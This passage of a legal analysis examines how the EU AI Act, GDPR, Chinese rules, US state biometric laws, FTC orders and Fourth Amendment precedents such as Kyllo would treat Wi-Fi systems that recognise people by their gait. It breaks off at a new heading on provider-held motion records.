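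The answer can also depend on where the system operates. The European Commission says people must take part consciously to be actively involved, so telling them about the system is not enough. It gives the example of a corridor that photographs the faces of registered visitors as they walk into a concert without stopping. The Commission considers these visitors actively involved, so the system is not remote. By analogy, an office could use a Wi-Fi gate to let in enrolled staff without operating a remote identification system, but using the same model in its meeting rooms would probably count as remote identification.

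### Does identity require a name?

The café does not know visitor 57's name, but the European Commission says in its draft that identity includes more than civil identity. The Commission also counts a police search as identification even if it shows only that a person's biometric profile is already in a database. The café's software does something similar when it matches today's walk to a signature from three weeks ago. It therefore probably establishes her identity, although the draft does not discuss returning customers.

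The draft is inconsistent on this point. It excludes "establishing links between criminal cases based on biometric samples" from biometric identification. But its examples of identification include comparing a burglar's face with traces from other crime scenes to see whether the same person was involved.

It also excludes software that analyses recordings of a single crime scene, even if it compares faces, because the dataset is closed and nobody is matched against an outside database. The café could argue that its gallery is closed too, since it contains only the café's own customers. That argument is not very convincing, because the gallery keeps growing and its purpose is to recognise people who return.

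The exclusion might apply to a system that groups an afternoon's recorded walks by person and then deletes all the data. It would probably not cover an operator who picked out one woman and searched for her in every room. The Commission accepts that a reference database may contain data about only one person, and it counts tracking someone by comparing their data with such a database as identification.

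### Is there a database inside a classifier?

The BFId model would still identify which of the 161 people was walking if its developers deleted every recording after training. The European Commission calls a reference database "indispensable" to remote biometric identification and expects the system to compare a person with all the data records in it. The earlier *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) also describe remote identification as comparison with a reference database, according to BioDiritto's summary. Taken literally, this wording does not cover a model that keeps no records of individuals.

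The mathematics makes the literal reading less convincing. A standard classifier condenses a walk into a vector h and gives each enrolled person k a score:

zₖ = wₖ·h + bₖ

The list of weights for that person is wₖ, and bₖ is a constant. The model outputs the person with the highest score. WhoFi's similarity score, q·gₖ, has almost the same form, with a stored signature gₖ in place of the weights. Both systems multiply a vector from the new walk by a stored vector for each enrolled person. The last layer of a 161-person classifier is in effect a table with 161 rows, and the computer compares each walk with every row.

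A signature comes from one person's walk, whereas the weight vector wₖ is trained on everyone's walks to capture what separates person k from the rest. A maker could therefore argue that wₖ is not person k's biometric data. But the Commission accepts that a reference database can be a "transformation" of biometric templates, and the EDPB has said that personal data can remain absorbed in a model's parameters. Also, if weights did not count, a developer could avoid the Act by replacing a gallery with a classifier that did the same job.

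The best arguments for excluding classifiers are that a recital cannot override the wording of an article and that courts tend to read bans backed by heavy fines narrowly. Article 12 also requires the system's logs to show which reference database it checked, which suggests that legislators expected the database to be a separate file. A court would probably still include classifiers because the definition is meant to be functional, but neither set of guidelines settles the question.

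XModal-ID uses video of the suspect as its reference. The Commission says a template made from a single picture or audio recording could serve as a reference database. Gait features that software has extracted from footage of a person walking should also count. An archive of security footage is probably not a reference database until someone has processed it into biometric data.

### Police identification in real time

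Article 5(1)(h) bans the use of real-time remote biometric identification for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces, with exceptions. A café is publicly accessible even if it is privately owned. Real time includes short delays, so the ban would probably cover a model that identifies someone only at the end of a four-second walk. The ban also applies to a café owner who runs the system on behalf of the police. If the militia in the protest example operated in the EU and its system met the definition of remote biometric identification, the ban would almost certainly cover its recognition of passers-by near the coffee shop.

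The exceptions allow police to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in serious crimes listed in an annex, which does not include attending a protest. According to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, police who use an exception must assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system. The Act also requires that national law permit the use and that a court or an independent authority authorise it. Police can seek this authorisation afterwards only in urgent cases.

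A Wi-Fi sensor may be in a public place while the person it detects is in a private one, or the reverse, which seldom happens with cameras. In the police search that Korany and colleagues proposed, the devices would be in a public street, but the suspect might be in a private flat. The Act does not say which location matters. The person's location seems the better test, because the ban is meant to protect people in public places.

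On that reading, the ban does not cover a live search of a private flat, a use that the technology's inventors specifically proposed. The Act's authorisation rule does not cover it either, because that rule applies only to searches that are not in real time. The Act's strictest safeguards would therefore not apply, but police would still have to follow the directive on police data and national rules on searching homes, and eventually the Act's general duties for high-risk systems.

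### Searches of stored recordings

Police could also store beamforming reports and analyse them days later. If officers are looking for a particular suspect, Article 26(10) requires a court or an administrative authority to authorise the search, either in advance or on a request made within 48 hours of the start. If the court or authority refuses, officers must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it.

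Police need no authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect, such as comparing a burglar's gait with police files to find out who the burglar is. The European Commission distinguishes this from finding out where a known suspect was. Police need authorisation, for example, to search a week of recordings from several cafés for that suspect.

The Act does not allow untargeted searches at all. In one of the Commission's examples, police have no specific suspect but scan everyone in the footage of a public square after a demonstration. Police would be doing the same kind of search if they analysed a café's Wi-Fi recordings to list everyone who passed on the way to a protest.

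These rules also apply to a system that only produces a shortlist. The Commission's examples of identification include a ranked list of candidates that investigators must check against other evidence, and Bhatia and colleagues suggest using Argus in this way. Police also may not base a decision that harms someone legally on the system's output alone.

Under one recital, clearly written with cameras in mind, police should base later searches on "a closed data set of legally acquired video footage". Taken literally, this would rule out searching radio recordings. More likely, legislators did not consider such recordings, since Article 26(10) is not limited to video.

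### Cafés, employers and internet providers

The ban on real-time identification does not apply to private operators acting for themselves. Their systems are still high-risk if they meet the definition of a remote biometric identification system. Springlex's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* (2024) lists these systems in general and excludes only verification, which checks whether someone is who they claim to be. The high-risk category also covers systems on private property. Being classified as high-risk does not make a system lawful, so the café would still need an exception from the GDPR's ban on processing biometric data.

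Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and sells it or puts it into service. The provider must manage risks, document the system, keep logs, state the system's accuracy, and use data that suit the setting where customers will use it. A company that relied on accuracy measured within a single visit, as in the BFId study, would have trouble meeting these requirements.

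The Act also requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before the café acts on it, even if the only result is a free coffee for visitor 57 on her tenth visit. Nobody can recognise her from a table of beamforming angles, so the staff would need a photograph or video to compare. The rule might therefore lead the café to add a camera to a system that had worked without one.

An internet provider could take on these duties through a software update. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as its new provider. If an EU company bought motion detection software and added alerts such as "Anna came home", it would probably become the provider of a remote identification system. Residents might have agreed to enrol, but they would not be presenting themselves to a sensor each time they crossed the hall, and guests would not have enrolled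 at all. The original supplier normally has to give the new provider technical information. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, removes this obligation if the supplier clearly specified that nobody should turn its software into a high-risk system.

### Research and personal use

Article 2, as amended, excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so the Karlsruhe experiments should fall outside the Act. The exclusion for testing a product before its release does not cover tests in real-world conditions. A company that wanted to try its recogniser on a café's customers would generally need their informed consent, which would be as hard to get from everyone in range as consent under the GDPR.

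If the man at the corner table follows strangers as a hobby, he could breach the GDPR without having any duties as a deployer under the AI Act. A deployer is the Act's term for a user with legal duties, and it excludes anyone who uses a system for a personal, non-professional activity. Unlike the GDPR's household exemption after *Ryneš*, this exclusion has no condition about public spaces.

A person who built the system himself might still have duties as a provider. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use", and its definition of a provider has no exception for hobbyists. Under a literal reading, someone who trained a gait recogniser on his own laptop would have to meet the same requirements as a company. Regulators probably did not intend this, and a court might avoid it by reading "supply" narrowly.

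### The rules in force in December 2026

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The July regulation, part of the Digital Omnibus package, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Unlike the proposed changes to the GDPR, it is already law. The European Parliament and Council set these dates for systems listed in Annex III, including remote biometric identification:

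| Rule | Whom it binds | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on real-time identification in public spaces, with exceptions | Police and those acting for them | In force since 2 February 2025 |
| General requirements for high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| Authorisation and other limits on later searches | Police | 2 December 2027 |
| Compliance of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

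The Act's high-risk duties therefore do not apply to the café's software in December 2026, and police can search stored Wi-Fi recordings without the authorisation that Article 26(10) will later require. Data protection law and national criminal procedure still apply to both the software and the searches.

Private operators may avoid the high-risk duties for longer. If a company lawfully puts at least one unit of a product on the market before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting those duties, unless the design changes significantly. A gait recognition router launched in November 2027 could stay on sale for years. Adding identification to an older motion detector after the deadline would probably not qualify for this exemption, because it would change what the system does.

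Authorities began enforcing the transparency rules earlier, on 2 August, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Under Article 50, anyone who professionally uses a biometric categorisation system must tell the people exposed to it, except in some law enforcement uses. A shop that used Wi-Fi to sort visitors by sex would normally have to inform them. Article 50 contains no equivalent duty for a shop that recognised each visitor individually, so for now that duty comes from the GDPR.

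### Rules that apply only to faces

One of the Act's bans, Article 5(1)(e), does depend on the type of biometric data. It prohibits AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting facial images from the internet or CCTV footage. The example in *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, also concerns facial images. A company that collected online videos of people walking and extracted only their gait would not fall under this ban, although the GDPR would still apply. If it also built a facial recognition database from the faces in those videos, the ban would cover that part of its work.

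China has a set of rules with this narrower scope. In March 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Public Security issued measures on the use of facial recognition technology, which took effect on 1 June. The measures allow facial recognition equipment in public places only if it is necessary for public security, and require a visible sign. They forbid it inside hotel rooms, public bathrooms and changing rooms. Organisations that store facial data on 100,000 people or more must register with the authorities.

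None of these rules applies to a Wi-Fi system that recognises gait, because it processes no facial information. A hotel that installed one in a guest's room would not breach the specific prohibition, even though the guest would have as much reason to object to it as to a face scanner. If police used face recognition to name the person in a video and then used XModal-ID to find that person behind a wall, the measures would cover only the face recognition.

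China's general privacy law, the Personal Information Protection Law, fills part of this gap. It treats biometric information as sensitive, whichever part of the body it describes, and restricts any equipment that identifies people in public places, not only cameras. Someone operating a hidden Wi-Fi recogniser in a shopping centre would probably have to put up a sign. In a hotel room, the operator would have to meet the general conditions for sensitive data, including a specific purpose, strict necessity and usually separate consent. The ban on facial recognition in hotel rooms would not apply.

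## Illinois and other American states: which body measurements count as biometric?

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, so most rules on how private companies use biometric data come from the states. Some of these state laws cover only data from certain parts of the body, as China's facial recognition measures do. Whether a state law covers Wi-Fi recognition depends largely on whether it covers gait.

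Suppose a shoe shop in Chicago uses the same kind of software as the café to recognise returning customers from beamforming reports sent by its card reader and a display screen. The shop stores a signature of each customer's walk but does not know their names. Assume the system still works after several weeks, although no published experiment has shown this for a large group.

### The closed list in Illinois

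Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (BIPA, 2008) gives people an unusually strong right to sue. Before a private company collects biometric data, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and must obtain a written release. It may not sell the data, and must destroy them when it no longer needs them or within three years of the person's last contact, whichever comes first. A person can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if these are higher. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court held that people can sue over a violation without proving any further harm.

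Since a 2024 amendment, repeated collection from one person by the same method has counted as a single violation. Before that, each scan counted separately, so a company that negligently scanned 2,000 people ten times each without a release could have faced claims of up to $20 million. The limit for the same scans is now $2 million. The law firm Venable's *Biometric Data in Focus* (2026) points out that the amendment didn't change the company's duties. Ferrero (2025) sees it as part of a wider move by the legislature and the courts away from interpretations that favour plaintiffs.

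The shop's customers would probably fail for a more basic reason, which is that BIPA's definition of a biometric identifier doesn't include gait. It covers a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a scan of hand or face geometry. This list is closed because the definition uses the word "means" rather than "includes". BIPA also excludes physical descriptions such as height and weight, which gives the shop another defence if its model recognises customers mainly by their build.

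BIPA also protects "biometric information", which it defines as information that is based on a biometric identifier and used to identify someone, "regardless of how it is captured, converted, stored, or shared". This definition excludes a Wi-Fi signature calculated from the way someone walks, although it covers a signature calculated from a face scan.

### Could a radio measurement be a scan of geometry?

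A customer's lawyer could argue that radio reflections depend on the shape of the body, so measuring them amounts to scanning its geometry. BIPA does not require a camera. In *Rivera v. Google* (2017), a federal court in Illinois let a claim over face templates made from photographs proceed, even though BIPA excludes photographs themselves. The court treated an identifier as a set of measurements of a specified part of the body, no matter how the company took them.

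This reasoning supports treating radio as a method of scanning, but the customer must still show that the shop scanned a hand or a face. A beamforming report combines reflections from the whole body. On a 160 MHz channel, a receiver can clearly separate two reflections by their delay only if their paths differ by about 1.9 metres (the speed of light divided by the channel width), and the paths from a customer's face and chest differ by far less. Direction does not help much either, because a row of four antennas spaced half a wavelength apart has a beam about 1.5 metres wide at three metres, enough to take in most of a person. The face may affect the signature slightly, but the shop never measures its geometry separately.

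The argument is much stronger for the antenna that Braga and colleagues used to identify people by their hands. If the shop used one at the till, a court could reasonably call the reading a scan of hand geometry. 3D-ID is a harder case. It reconstructs the body, including the head and hands, but much of the detail comes from a standard body model fitted to the radio data, so a court might doubt that it had measured the customer's own face.

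Customers might also have trouble bringing a BIPA claim because the shop does not know their names. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit rejected a BIPA claim over numerical "face signatures" that Facebook calculated from photographs of people without accounts. The court found that Facebook could not identify these people from the signatures. The shop's position is weaker because it stores its signatures to recognise the same person again, whereas Facebook did not keep its own. But this difference matters only if a customer can first show that the shop scanned a listed part of the body.

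Customers could try more general privacy or consumer protection laws instead. Amazon and its doorbell-camera company Ring are defending such a lawsuit over Familiar Faces, a face recognition feature. *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit* (Kimery, 2026) reports the companies' argument that plaintiffs cannot use broader state laws to create biometric claims that lawmakers did not authorise. The companies also say that the plaintiffs have not shown that Ring processed their faces. The shoe shop's customers would find it even harder to show that the shop had processed their data, because they cannot see the sensor.

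### The same shop in other states

Texas law would not help the shop's customers either. The state's *Business and Commerce Code* lists the same parts of the body as the Illinois law, but refers to a "record" of hand or face geometry instead of a "scan". A company must inform people and get their consent before capturing a listed identifier for a commercial purpose, but the consent doesn't have to be in writing. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation.

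Since January 2026, Texas has also exempted some uses of AI. A company may use biometric identifiers to develop and train an AI system without following these rules, unless someone uses the system to identify a specific individual. A separate exemption covers AI for preventing or detecting illegal activity, so even a shop that used AI to recognise faces might be exempt if its purpose was to catch shoplifters.

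California's definition of biometric information, as quoted by the data protection software company Proteus-Cyber, lists "gait patterns or rhythms". It covers characteristics that a company uses, or intends to use, to establish someone's identity. Because the shop intended to recognise people, it could not easily avoid this definition by arguing that its system made too many mistakes. It might still argue that an unreliable gait record does not "contain identifying information", which the definition also requires for gait.

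But California does not generally require a company to ask adults for consent before collecting such data. The company must give notice, and customers can tell it to limit its use of their sensitive information, a right mentioned in the California Legislature's *SB 1223* (2024). The law applies only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue, so it might not cover a single shoe shop. State regulators enforce these rules, and individuals can sue only over some data breaches.

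Washington's My Health My Data Act is the best fit for the shop. The definitions in the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 19.373.010* count gait as biometric data and biometric data as consumer health data, so the act covers the signatures even if they reveal nothing about an illness. The act does not define gait, which the law firm BCLP, using a dictionary, reads as a manner of walking. Customers standing at the till are not walking, but the act's list of examples is not exhaustive, and its general definition of biometric data includes physiological characteristics. The act could therefore also cover a system like Argus, which recognises people who stand still.

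The act protects consumers "however identified", including by a unique identifier, so it can apply even if the shop does not know a customer's name. The data must still identify a consumer, alone or combined with other data. If the shop's matches were little better than guesses, this condition would give the shop a better defence than California's definition does. The act also excludes people acting in an employment context, so it does not protect the shop's sales staff, even though the router would record them all day.

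Eduverse's *Washington — RCW 19.375 (biometric identifiers)* notes that the act has no size threshold and allows private lawsuits through the state's Consumer Protection Act. But a plaintiff under that law has to show an injury to their business or property, which is difficult for someone whose only complaint is that a shop recognised them. Illinois gives people a stronger right to sue, but its law does not protect gait as Washington's does.

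### Laws with general wording

Washington also has an older biometric law. Its definition, in the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 19.375.010*, covers "other unique biological patterns or characteristics" that a company uses to identify a specific individual. It excludes photographs, video and audio recordings, and data generated from them, but not Wi-Fi recordings. The law could therefore cover a gait signature made from Wi-Fi measurements but not one made from security footage, even if both described the same walk. The shop could still argue that a walk is behaviour rather than a biological characteristic.

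The law applies only when a company enrols someone in a database for a commercial purpose, which essentially means selling or disclosing the identifier for unrelated marketing. It might cover a mall that sold the signatures to advertisers, but probably not a shop that kept them to itself.

Many states now have comprehensive privacy laws, which cover most kinds of personal data. The think tank Future of Privacy Forum's *Anatomy of a State Comprehensive Privacy Law* (2025) counts 19 such laws from June 2018 to June 2024. According to the forum, Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont followed in 2026, bringing the total to 23.

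State laws differ in how they treat data that a company has not yet used to recognise anyone. Louisiana's law treats biometric data as sensitive only if a company processes them to identify an individual, LexBlog explains. Maryland's treats them as sensitive whether or not a company uses them that way, Biometric Update reports. Colorado extended some biometric protections to employees, but individuals cannot sue to enforce them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Requirements on the Collection and Use of Biometrics in Colorado* (2025) suggests that court decisions on Illinois's BIPA could influence how Colorado's attorney general interprets these protections.

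| Law | Does it cover gait? | Must the data be used to identify? | Who may sue? | Consent required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, BIPA | No | For biometric information, yes; the listed identifiers have no such condition in the text | Anyone affected | Written release before collection |
| Texas | No | The list has no such condition | Attorney general | Notice and consent before capture |
| California | Yes, by name | Actual or intended use is enough | State regulators; individuals over some data breaches | Generally none for adults, who can limit later use |
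| Washington, My Health My Data Act | Yes, by name | The data must identify a consumer | Attorney general; individuals with an injury to business or property | Opt-in, unless the data are needed for a service the person requested |
| Washington, older law | Perhaps | Yes | Attorney general | Notice, consent or a way to prevent later commercial use |
| Comprehensive state laws | Often unclear | Usually | Usually the attorney general | Usually opt-in for sensitive data |

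### Consent without an account

Legislators passed the My Health My Data Act largely because of worries about health apps and wearables, whose makers can ask for consent when someone creates an account. The shoe shop's customers never create an account, but the act makes no exception for companies that have no convenient way to ask for consent.

Consent under the act requires a clear affirmative act agreeing to a specific use. Accepting general terms is not enough, nor is closing or muting a message. A sign on the door saying that customers agree to recognition by entering would therefore probably fail, because walking in to look at shoes does not clearly show agreement to be recognised. The shop may collect data without consent if it needs them for a product or service the customer has requested, but it does not need to recognise customers to sell them shoes. Terms.Law's *Washington My Health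 My Data Act* explains that the shop would need a separate consent to share the signatures with another company.

The shop also cannot measure everyone first and ask for consent afterwards. The act's definition of "collect" includes inferring, deriving and processing data in any manner, so calculating a signature to check whether a customer has agreed already counts as collection. The café faces the same problem under the GDPR. Taken literally, the Washington rule nearly prohibits recognition in an open shop.

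The act's rules on notice and deletion are less suited to a shop. A company must link to its health-data policy from its homepage, which the act defines as a page of a website or app, so the shop could comply without any customer seeing the policy. Customers can ask the company to delete their data, but it has to authenticate the request and need not comply if reasonable efforts to do so fail. That could often happen in the shop, for the same reasons as in the café.

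A household product such as WiFi Motion has an account holder but raises the same problem for everyone else. A list of times when something moved is probably not health data by itself. It could become health data if the company used repeated movement at three in the morning to infer that a resident had insomnia, because the act covers health information inferred from other data. The act would cover breathing measurements more directly, as vital signs, if the company could link them to a person. Ticking a box to accept the general service agreement would not count as the account holder's consent to either use.

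One of the act's rules may cover Wi-Fi sensing better. It prohibits anyone from using a geofence, a virtual boundary around a place, to identify or track people seeking care at a clinic. The definition of a geofence includes Wi-Fi data and "any other form of spatial or location detection", and does not require the person to carry a device. A company that used Wi-Fi to recognise patients as they entered a clinic could therefore break this rule, which has no exception for consent.

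### Bills to exempt mathematical representations

In September 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *It's Just Math*, by Jordan Francis, described a new exemption that state legislatures across the country were considering, and said it had revived old debates about what counts as biometric data.

The Illinois General Assembly's bill *SB3122* (2026) would remove from the definition of a biometric identifier any information that a company has converted to a "mathematical representation", such as a string of numbers, if nobody can use it to recreate the identifier. It would also let companies collect biometric data for security purposes, such as preventing theft, without a written release. Before suing, people would have to give the company 30 days to correct the violation.

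Supporters of such exemptions argue that a thief would gain little by stealing a template, the numerical summary that recognition software stores, because it cannot be turned back into a face or fingerprint and is useless outside the system that made it. This fits one of the reasons Illinois legislators gave for BIPA in 2008, that people can change a stolen social security number but not a stolen fingerprint. The argument seems even stronger for Wi-Fi, since a BFId model trained at one position was mostly useless at another in the same room.

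Critics can object that recognising someone doesn't require reversing a template, even if they accept that templates are hard to reverse. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* describes matching as a comparison of templates. According to Biometric Update, a biometric hash, a string of characters designed to be irreversible, can also confirm that the same person has returned. If the shoe shop stores a vector for a customer and her walk the next week produces a similar one, the shop has recognised her without reversing either vector, so the exemption addresses identity theft but not tracking.

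Whether templates are irreversible is also disputed. One Biometric Update article describes ordinary templates as decodable, unlike hashes, and another reports that even hashes with added random data are not completely safe from reversal. Under SB 3122, a better method of reconstruction could bring templates back under the law even if companies used them as before. The bill does not say who would have to prove that a template was irreversible.

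Industry representatives also argue that the law should treat technologies that detect or describe people differently from those that identify them, because the risks are different. The Future of Privacy Forum's *When is a Biometric No Longer a Biometric?* summarises this argument. It is a good reason for lighter rules on a system that only counts customers, but it does not justify exempting the shoe shop's signatures, which are meant to recognise people.

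SB 3122 was introduced on 2 February 2026 and went to the Senate's Assignments committee the same day. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3122* (2026) recorded no further action by April. Two House bills from 2025, HB 2838 and HB 3667, contain a similar exemption, according to BCLP's tracker. In July 2026, Venable described BIPA's main duties as unchanged.

Alabama took a different approach in HB 351, a comprehensive privacy law that its governor signed on 16 April. DLA Piper (2026) summarised the bill as exempting AI models from which nobody can extract personally identifiable data. Under a version published by the Alabama Legislature, a model does not inherently contain such data unless someone has explicitly embedded it in the algorithm. That version's definition of a model excludes any downstream system or application that uses the model.

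### What would remain covered

An exemption like the one in SB 3122 would matter most for faces and fingerprints, because BIPA probably does not cover gait anyway. If a shop converted each face scan to an irreversible vector, the exemption would mean that the vector was not a biometric identifier. The vector would probably not be "biometric information" either, because BIPA excludes information derived from anything excluded from the definition of an identifier. The shop could then recognise customers' faces without a written release if it kept only the vectors. Customers might still have a claim over the original scan, though the bill's reference to information "captured and converted" suggests that its sponsor wanted to exempt the whole process.

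In a state that protects gait, similar wording would remove most of that protection. A signature system like WhoFi stores only vectors, which contain too little information to reproduce the original walk in full. A company could delete the raw Wi-Fi measurements after each visit and keep recognising people from the vectors.

Classifiers such as BFId store weights instead of signatures. Under the Alabama wording, a developer could argue that nobody had explicitly embedded personal information in these weights, because training produced them from everyone's recordings together. Making that argument would be easier than passing the EU's test for anonymous models, which such a classifier would probably fail. But Alabama's exemption excludes downstream systems, so even if the file of weights were exempt, the shop's software that uses it to label customers would not be.

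SB 3122 would also exclude from the definition of "person" anyone with whom a company has no knowing contact and of whom it is not aware. If a shop's hidden sensors recorded a neighbour's movements through a wall, the shop could argue that the law did not protect her because nobody there knew about her, even if its software recognised her every day.

### The Federal Trade Commission's model-deletion orders

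Congress is considering a House bill, the SECURE Data Act, that would replace much of this state law with a single standard. The Security Industry Association's *Federal Privacy and AI Bills Are Gaining Traction* (2026) counts 24 state laws that the bill would replace. The association, which represents companies that sell security equipment, considers the single standard the bill's most valuable feature. The Algorithmic Update's *May 2026* (2026) says that the bill adopts some of the narrowest state definitions, including the one for biometric data. The bill could therefore weaken protection in states whose laws name gait.

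The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can already act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Its May 2023 policy statement on biometric information covers characteristic movements, such as gait. It also covers data derived from recordings of such traits if someone could reasonably identify the person from that data, so converting a walk into a vector would not exempt it. The FTC warns in the statement that secret or unexpected collection may be unfair in itself. A practice is legally unfair if it causes substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The shoe shop's customers could hardly avoid a sensor they did not know about, but the FTC would still have to show a substantial injury.

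The statement explains how the FTC interpreted its powers in 2023. It is not a regulation, and the commission can withdraw or ignore it. The FTC's leadership has changed since then, so it is uncertain how much weight the statement would have in a Wi-Fi case today.

The FTC's orders against particular companies are binding, and two of them required the companies to delete models as well as data. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, told users it would not apply face recognition unless they turned it on. According to the FTC's complaint, the feature was on by default for most users, and the company used some of their photos to develop recognition technology. For a time, it offered a choice only to users in Illinois, Texas, Washington and the EU. Under the 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

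The FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is closer to the shop example. Rite Aid's stores used face recognition to look for people suspected of shoplifting. The FTC said the system produced thousands of false matches, which led employees to follow, search or accuse innocent customers. In December 2023, Rite Aid agreed to stop using face recognition for security for five years, and to delete the photographs and any models developed from them.

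These orders do not depend on whether a state classifies a vector or a model weight as biometric. If the FTC showed that the shoe shop had collected its recordings unfairly, it could seek to have the signatures deleted, along with any model trained on them. But both cases ended in settlements, which bind only the companies involved and set no precedent for gait. The FTC would also find it harder to bring a case against a shop that promised nothing and used its matches only to offer discounts, since Everalbum had broken a promise and Rite Aid's customers had suffered visible harm.

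## American police and the home: from thermal imaging to router records

State laws on biometric data mostly regulate companies. The main limit on American police is the Fourth Amendment, which protects "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches. A court first decides whether the police conducted a search. If so, they usually needed a warrant, which a magistrate can issue only with probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. Otherwise, the amendment does not apply, and the police need no grounds for suspicion.

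Suppose police want to know whether a suspect was at home on Monday night. They could scan the home from the street, demand motion records from the internet provider, or accept recordings from a neighbour. Different rules apply to each method, even though all three might reveal the same thing.

### A thermal imager in Oregon

The leading precedent on sensing a home from outside is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kyllo v. United States* (2001). A federal agent suspected Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana in his home in Florence, Oregon. Growing marijuana indoors usually requires hot, high-intensity lamps, so at 3:20 one morning in January 1992, two agents scanned the building from the street with a thermal imager. The scan took a few minutes and showed that the garage roof and a side wall were warmer than the rest of the home. A magistrate issued a warrant based on the scan, tips and utility bills,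 and agents found more than 100 plants.

The court held, by five votes to four, that the scan was itself a search. Under its ruling, police search a home when they use "sense-enhancing technology" to learn anything about the interior that they could otherwise have learned only by physically entering. The court said this applies "at least" where the technology is "not in general public use".

The government argued that the imager recorded only heat that had left the house. The majority replied that a powerful microphone also picks up only sound that has left the house. By the same reasoning, police could not justify recording a home's beamforming reports (BFI) just because the signals reach the street. The government also argued that the scan revealed nothing intimate. The majority answered that all details of a home are intimate, and that even a crude imager might show when someone takes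 a nightly bath. A record showing only movement at 23:15 should therefore receive the same protection as a picture.

The majority wanted a rule that would also cover more advanced devices, and mentioned several that the Justice Department was then developing, including a "Radar Flashlight" for detecting people through walls. The four dissenters compared escaping heat to the smell of cooking, which anyone outside may notice. But they would have restricted technology that gave police the equivalent of being inside. Using XModal-ID through the wall of a home would probably be a search under either view.

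### Whether Wi-Fi sensing is in general public use

The court did not say how common a technology must be to count as in general public use. Justice Stevens noted in dissent that manufacturers had made thousands of thermal imagers and that anyone could rent one by phone, but the majority still considered thermal imaging far from routine. Wi-Fi receivers are much more common, and almost any laptop can record BFI.

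However, an ordinary laptop cannot identify someone walking around next door without a model trained to recognize people from Wi-Fi signals, and only a few laboratories have built one. The outcome may therefore depend on whether "the technology" means the receiver alone or the receiver and the model together.

One passage in *Kyllo* helps the police. The majority agreed with the dissenters that drawing an inference is not a search, and said the search was the measurement of emissions from the house. Police could argue that a common receiver does the measuring and the unusual model only draws inferences. But the majority also said that a measurement can still be a search when police must draw inferences from it, and its rule depends on what police learn with the help of technology. Police would learn almost nothing about the interior from a receiver without a model, so treating the two as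 one technology seems more faithful to the rule.

The precedent behind the condition also favours the resident. In that case, police had looked into a fenced garden from an aircraft at 1,000 feet. The court allowed this because private and commercial flights were routine, so the owner could not reasonably expect that nobody would look down. Wi-Fi is also in everyday use, but people don't use it to watch their neighbours, and even the motion detection on millions of routers mainly shows customers what is happening in their own homes.

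This could change if members of the public commonly used sensing on other people's homes. Stevens called the general-use condition "somewhat perverse" because it could remove protection just as a technology became more threatening. The majority said only that general use "may be a factor", and it did not hold that police may freely use any common device. In 2026, a court would probably treat Wi-Fi sensing of a home as a search, though no court appears to have decided the question.

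### Police radar in Wichita

Police already have Doppler radar devices that detect people through walls. Like Wi-Fi sensing, they rely on the way a moving body changes a reflected radio signal. *United States of America v. Steven J. Denson* (Gorsuch, 2014), an opinion of the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit, describes one case. Steven Denson, who had a conviction for armed robbery, had stopped reporting to his probation officer. Officers with an arrest warrant found his name on a utility account for a house in Wichita, Kansas. Before entering, they used a handheld radar that could detect breathing and movement, and it registered someone inside. They arrested Denson in the house and found guns that he could not legally possess.

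The court said using such a device without a search warrant raised "grave Fourth Amendment questions", but it did not answer them. Other facts already gave the officers probable cause to believe Denson was home. He had no reported earnings and was hiding from the authorities, it was 8:30 on a weekday morning, and the electricity meter was spinning unusually fast. Denson accepted that the police had learned these facts independently of the radar, so his conviction stood.

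*Denson* is therefore a weak precedent on radar, but it shows how police could use Wi-Fi sensing without a court ever ruling on it, because a court can disregard the sensing if the remaining evidence is sufficient. The Supreme Court left a similar possibility open in *Kyllo* when it sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid without the thermal scan.

Denson also used the radar reading to challenge the officers' search of the house. Police making an arrest may quickly check for other people who could endanger them, but Denson argued that the radar had detected only one person, so the officers had no reason to look for anyone else. Gorsuch agreed that police cannot use a radar reading when it helps them and ignore it when it does not. But the record did not show whether the device covered the whole house or could distinguish one person from several. Wi-Fi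 has similar limits. LeakyBeam missed roughly a third of the people who kept still, so police could not use it to rule out a second occupant.

Accuracy affects what police may do with a Wi-Fi identification, but not whether obtaining it was a search. Probable cause requires a "fair probability", which can be less than 50%. With XModal-ID's error rate of about 15%, a match would raise a 50% chance that the person inside is the suspect to 85%, but it would raise a 1% chance to only about 5%. A match would help to confirm a strong suspicion, but it would hardly justify raiding a house chosen almost at random.

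### Motion records held by a provider

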